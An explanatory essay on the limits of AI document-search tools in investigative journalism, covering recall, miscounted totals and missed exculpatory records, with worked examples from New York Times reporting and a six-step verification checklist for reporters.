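Newsrooms usually describe this work as looking for a needle in a haystack, a phrase Seward used in an interview with Depth Perception. One could argue from this that recall matters little to journalists, because a story needs genuine documents that the reporter has understood, but not every document on the subject. If a tool misses one, the newspaper may lose a story, but the stories it prints are still true.

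An imperfect tool can still be useful for finding leads. One New York Times reporter had the names of 10,000 people who had registered for a tax cut in Puerto Rico. The paper's AI team ran a web search on each name and had a model look for signs that interested the reporter. The results weren't entirely accurate, according to Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy*, but they showed the reporter whom to call first. In another case, the paper received more than 500 hours of leaked video from an election interference group shortly before an election. Without software, it would have missed almost everything in the video, so even a tool with poor recall would have been a great improvement.

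Missing documents matter more when a sentence in the story depends on them. In February 2026, several newsrooms reported that the Epstein release was missing records about a woman who had made an allegation against President Trump. Trump has consistently denied any wrongdoing in connection with Epstein. According to news reports summarised by Fortune (2026), the FBI interviewed the woman four times, but the release included a summary of only one interview.

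To report this, journalists needed evidence that the other interviews took place and a search good enough to show that the summaries weren't in the release. A tool with low recall could easily have produced the same apparent gap by missing summaries that were there. Because files had been disappearing from the site and coming back, the journalists' finding also had to be true on a particular date. An NPR reporter who worked on the story carefully said on PBS that the claim had only one other mention in the files "that we were able to look at". That wording also allows for documents that the department never released. Columbia Journalism Review (2026) reported that the department was still withholding millions of files.

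A model's count can be too high or too low. Suppose that 600 of 10,000 posts mention raids on migrants. If a model recognises 85% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it finds 510 real cases and adds 188 false ones. The total of 698 is too high, even though the model missed 90 posts. If reporters check all 698, they can safely write "at least 510", because any missed posts would only raise the true number.

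The Times used similar wording about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. It ran two image-recognition models on 525,000 images and reported that at least 41% of posts likely contained sexualised images of women. "At least" allows for images the models missed, and "likely" allows for images they flagged wrongly.

Duplicates can also inflate search counts. The Times counted more than 38,000 references in the Epstein files to Trump, his wife, his Mar-a-Lago club and related terms. If the files contain six copies of an email that mentions him, a raw search counts it six times. The Times total doesn't show how many separate emails or events involve him.

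A reported trend can be wrong even if every example is real. The Times scored more than six million words of Trump's speeches for features such as rambling, then used checked examples in a story about how his rhetoric had changed over a decade. Such a comparison is reliable only if the tool misses about the same share of passages in every period. If two years each have 100 rambling passages, but the tool finds 60 in the first and 80 in the second because the later transcripts are better, the count will rise by a third even though the amount of rambling didn't change.

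A claim that a document is the first or only one of its kind depends on all the other documents. In its search for Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, the Times used AI to look for unusual grammar and technical terms in hundreds of thousands of mailing-list posts. The results pointed to a single suspect, and the paper checked the analysis against the posts. It also had to establish that other people on the list did not share the suspect's writing habits. Each time the tool missed one of those habits in someone else's post, the suspect would have looked more distinctive.

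The argument is weakest for exculpatory material, which is evidence in favour of the person a story accuses. The other mention NPR found was in an FBI list of claims against Trump. The FBI had marked many of the claims unverifiable or not credible but sent this one to a field office for further investigation. If a search tool splits such a list into passages, it may return a claim without the FBI's note on it. This would make a claim the FBI rejected look stronger than it was and might make one it pursued look weaker.

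A reporter can treat someone unfairly in this way without writing anything false. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) points out that appearing in the Epstein files is not a sign of wrongdoing. Steve Eder, a Times investigative reporter quoted by DW, says that documents aren't verified or accurate just because they are public. A reporter who finds an incriminating email therefore has a particular reason to look for the documents that explain it.

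### Matching the check to the claim

A reporter can check an AI-assisted finding in six steps. The first two catch fabrication and misreading, and the other four are for omissions.

1. Open the cited document and find the passage. This catches invented quotations and citations that lead nowhere.
2. Check who made the statement, whether the document really argues the point or only mentions it, and whether it is the right document. Hagar and colleagues recommend questions like these because they found so many overstatements and lost attributions.
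3. Read the surrounding material, such as the rest of the email thread, the attachments and any copies with fewer redactions.
4. Look for evidence against the finding. It is best to ask a colleague who hasn't seen the tool's answer, and to word the searches neutrally so that they don't suggest the expected result.
5. Check the ledger for files that the tool failed to process, and sample the documents it rejected.
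6. Ask the person named in the story, and others who were involved. They may know about documents that the search missed or that were never in the file.

Few sentences need all six steps.

| Sentence in the story | Steps needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The board discussed the valve on 12 June" | 1 and 2 | The minutes prove it |
| "At least 12 managers received the reports" | 1 and 2 for each name | Missing names don't make it false |
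| "Twelve managers received the reports" | 1 to 5 | One missing name makes it false |
| "The directors first learned of the valve in June" | All six, including reading everything they sent or received before June | One earlier document makes it false |
| "The plant manager took no action" | All six | It accuses someone on the basis of absence |

For the last sentence, suppose the tool finds an email showing that Marta Lind, the plant manager, received a report about the valve in April. The reporter writes, "Lind received the warning in April and took no action." The email is genuine, so the first half passes steps 1 and 2. But the email contains no evidence about what Lind did next, even though it seems to support the whole sentence.

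The reporter reads the rest of the thread and finds no reply. A colleague then collects all 340 messages that Lind sent in April and May. Reading them at 30 seconds each takes just under three hours. In one, with the subject line "Line 2 again", Lind asks head office for money to replace the valve. The tool had missed this message because it didn't mention the report or use the word "valve".

If Lind had made the request in a letter and the tool couldn't read the scan, the colleague's search would have missed the letter too, but the ledger would list the scan among the failed files. If she had made the request by phone, there might be no document, and the reporter could learn of the request only by asking her. The person a story accuses is often the best check on omissions, because they know what happened and have good reason to point out what is missing. They may also lie, so the reporter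 should ask for a document or a witness to support their account.

Tangermann asks how useful an AI tool is if reporters have to double-check everything it does. Checking for fabrication is manageable because a reporter checking a story with 40 citations has to open only 40 documents, however large the file is. Checking for omissions takes more work as the file grows, so it makes sense to save that effort for the sentences that need it, or to rewrite them so they need less checking. For example, "The earliest board minutes to mention the valve are from June" is almost as informative as "The directors first learned of the valve in June", and a reporter can verify it by reading only the minutes.

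Newsrooms can also publish the documents where privacy and source protection allow. Readers can then find what the reporters missed, as the BBC's listener did, although the story may already be in print by then.

### Errors that reach print

None of these newsrooms or studies describes a published error caused by an AI tool reading only part of a file. The closest documented case is the Veterans Affairs script that assessed contracts from their first 10,000 characters, but that was a government tool, and journalists exposed it.

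The lack of a known example is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Newspapers normally publish a correction only after someone notices a mistake, and a missing document is hard to notice. A correction also doesn't have to explain how the mistake happened. Seward told Digiday that he lives in fear of an error that is in some way attributable to AI, but that the Times would never blame AI for one because the responsibility is always the newsroom's. This is a sound rule for accountability, but it makes these errors harder to count. If a newspaper corrected the date the directors learned of the valve, readers couldn't tell whether a reporter had misread a memo or a search tool had never opened it.
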